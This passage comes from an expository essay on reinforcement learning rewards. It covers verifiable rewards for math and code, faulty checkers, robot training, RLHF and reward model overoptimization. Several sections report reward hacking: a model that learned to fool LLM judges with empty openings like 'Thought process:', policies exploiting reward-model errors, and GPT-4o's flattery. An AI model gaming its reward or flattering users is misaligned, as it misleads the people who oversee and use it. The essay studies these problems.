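Reinforcement learning can therefore work in a simulated world without a score if the agent begins with some competence and people supply enough feedback. But few projects can afford to collect millions of marks. Even testing agents with people is a burden. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), a later DeepMind paper spanning several video games, describes human evaluation as its most general method but also the "slowest and most expensive".

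### Exact rewards for mathematics and code

Some tasks outside games also have answers that a program can check, either by comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer or by running code on test cases. Researchers call the outcome a verifiable reward. These tasks have most of the advantages of a game: the learner can try the same problem repeatedly, mistakes harm nobody, and each check uses almost no resources.

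In *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained language model such rewards without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. They used GRPO, the algorithm already mentioned for translation. If 4 of 16 sampled answers to a problem are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then counts as (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one as about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers, and all the reasoning that led to them, more likely.

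During training, the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with this gain, so the exact reward was useful well outside games.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability the model gained from training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 90 attempts. Training can raise that 5% to 60% without enabling the model to solve any new problems. Similarly, the translation systems mostly learned to assign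 higher probability to words they already ranked highly. *ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite after much longer training on more varied tasks, including success on problems that the original model never solved.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker can be wrong too. It may reject "0.5" because the answer sheet has "1/2", or accept a faulty program because no test covers the fault. Wrong rejections mostly slow learning, but wrong approvals are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Sumyk and Kosovan describe work by Cai and colleagues (2025) that corrects for different rates of the two errors, much as in the yes/no case described earlier.

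In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues showed that a Qwen model could improve at mathematics without an accurate checker. Correct rewards raised its score on a standard test by about 29 points, rewards for wrong answers by about 24, and random rewards by about 21. Rewarding wrong answers or rewarding at random mostly failed to help models from other families. Shao and colleagues suspect that training amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of working through problems in computer code.

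As with the constant reward of 1 in translation, a rising score doesn't prove that the learner used its feedback. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen model had probably already seen the test problems. Only accurate rewards helped reliably on newly generated calculations, which the model couldn't have memorised.

Many answers vary too much for a simple comparison, so researchers often let a language model decide whether an answer matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that several of these judges often approved answers that contained only a colon or the words "Thought process:". The researchers discovered the problem when a model in training began to produce such openings instead of solutions. A fixed set of answers might never have exposed the weakness, but a learner that tries millions of answers finds and exploits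 it.

### Answers without a key

Training a model on problems with checkable answers may also improve its performance on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on mathematics alone in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its other abilities, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them. But the other tasks included answering questions about a text and following instructions, which benchmark programs can score. The experiment doesn't establish that training on mathematics makes a model better at tasks that are harder to check, such as consoling a friend or choosing a scenic view.

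A compromise is to break a vague judgement into smaller ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave an AI judge a list of criteria for each question. For a medical question, one criterion might be whether the answer includes advice to seek urgent care. Models trained this way did better on medical questions than models whose judge gave one overall score. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and a bad answer can satisfy all of them.

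For the final version of its model, DeepSeek supplemented checkers with reward models trained on preferences to judge whether general answers were helpful and harmless.

### Robots and desktop software

Real-world robots have no simulator to restart them and no program to compute their reward, but some of their tasks have an obvious outcome, such as whether a plug is in its socket. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people label each attempt as a success or failure. They compared their own method, which used one demonstration, with an existing method that started from 20.

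| Task | Training time | 20 demonstrations | One demonstration with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB stick | 8 minutes | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Both methods learned from the same kind of label, so better feedback can't explain the difference. An exact label is of little use if the robot never does anything that earns a positive one. The new method steers the arm back when it strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, and replays part of the demonstration when the arm gets stuck. This guidance ends once the arm can succeed with almost none.

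If a surgical robot is rewarded only for complete success, an attempt in which it lifts a needle and then drops it earns the same reward as one in which it never touches the needle. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to identify, from images of recorded attempts, the furthest stage each attempt reached and when it first got there. The program gave extra credit to the actions around that moment and mixed the recordings into the robot's training.

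| Feedback on five simulated tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward for complete success only | 12.3% |
| The same, with GPT-5.4's reports on recorded attempts | 75.2% |
| The same, with true stages from the simulator | 88.6% |

The reports had the exact stage right in only 33% to 58% of recordings, depending on the task, but were usually within one stage. Reports for 960 recordings cost about $7.20. In a separate, longer test, asking for a stage and a time led to 84.2% success, while asking the same model for one overall score led to 76.8%.

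The jump from 12.3% to 75.2% overstates what the AI's judgement contributed, because the learner also received the recordings, which came from an agent trained on detailed rewards that only a simulator can supply. In another test, success fell from 84.8% to 73.3% when the recordings came from an agent trained without those rewards, and to 33.7% when they came from random movements. On the needle task, merely copying all the good recordings gave 30.2% success, compared with 86.8% for the full method. Copying helped, as it did at eBay, but here the feedback added much more.

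The simulator also continued to reward complete success, so the AI helped the robot towards an already defined goal. On a real arm that had to pick up a block, the method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Scoring every frame of the same recordings led to 11 successes.

In Sumyk and Kosovan's study of desktop agents, an AI judge supplied the only reward. The published error rates imply that on Linux it rejected about half of the successes and approved about a quarter of the failures. Correcting for these error rates gives an approval a reward of 3.3 and a rejection a reward of −1.1.

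Yet on Linux, training on the uncorrected judgements alone raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 14.9 for the corrected ones. The paper's conclusion that uncorrected judgements slightly hurt performance on this test contradicts its own results. The correction mattered much more on Windows, where the success rate was 33.1% before training, 35.7% after training on uncorrected judgements and 44.2% after training on corrected ones.

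It isn't obvious why rescaling the rewards should matter when the agent gets only one reward per task. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that in theory such rescaling should not affect the learning method, though the size of the rewards can affect training stability in practice. The comparison is better evidence that an agent can learn from a bad judge than that this correction is the best way to use one.

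### Why chatbots learn from preferences

Chatbots are the best reason to doubt Riezler's warning. Their developers train them on human preferences, without a game score, and hundreds of millions of people find the result useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. The rankers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but people still preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no such training.

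The model didn't have to learn language from those rankings because, before it received its first reward, it had already learned to write from an enormous amount of text and then from people's example answers. Many of the answers it might give were already good, and feedback only had to make them more common. An untrained agent in BASALT, or a translation system given a new kind of text, has much more to learn from feedback.

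Developers also keep the changes small. They subtract a penalty from the reward R that grows as the new model departs from the one it started as:

R − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.23. The answer stays that likely only if the reward model scores it far enough above the alternatives to offset the penalty. This discourages the model from giving strange answers that no person has judged.

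Finally, the reward model can score as many outputs as the learner produces, which restores the plentiful feedback of a game. Text also makes rating easier for people. As Abramson and colleagues point out, a language model can answer the same prompt twice, which gives a rater two comparable answers. This is harder with a robot, because its first attempt may rearrange the kitchen and so change the starting conditions for the second.

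Chatbots therefore show that human judgement is not too noisy to learn from. But their developers succeeded by supplying much of what Riezler thought was missing, and they used a great many human demonstrations to do so. In the translation study, having too few scores did more harm than having noisy ones. A reward model addresses that shortage by supplying unlimited predictions of human judgements, though these are not themselves human judgements.

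### When the reward model stops being a guide

The difference appears when training optimizes the reward too strongly. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model rated highly. At first, people liked the summaries more. With further training, the predicted ratings kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model rated higher were the ones people liked less.

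Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an experiment without human raters. A large reward model played the part of the people and labelled answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers could then optimise against a small model and look up the "true" score at any time. They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the program samples n answers and keeps the one the reward model likes best, the true score changes by roughly

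d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

α describes how useful the reward model is at the start, and β how quickly its errors take over. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the penalty.) The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it began at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gains are:

| Answers sampled | True gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
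| 147 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 |

The reward model's own score rises with each row of the table. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In their experiments, penalizing departures from the original model helped no more than stopping training early would have.

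These curves date from 2022 and describe much smaller models than today's, but later work hasn't eliminated the problem. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in those methods. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail altogether if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing the rare answers it overrates slightly more often, while staying close to the original model and becoming no more useful. Better predictions of what people click on wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, which some users did reward.

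One training stage of DeepSeek's 2025 model used both a preference-based reward and rewards from checkers for mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues used the checkers for all 1,700 steps but added the preference-based reward only for the last 400, because longer training on it could lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors.
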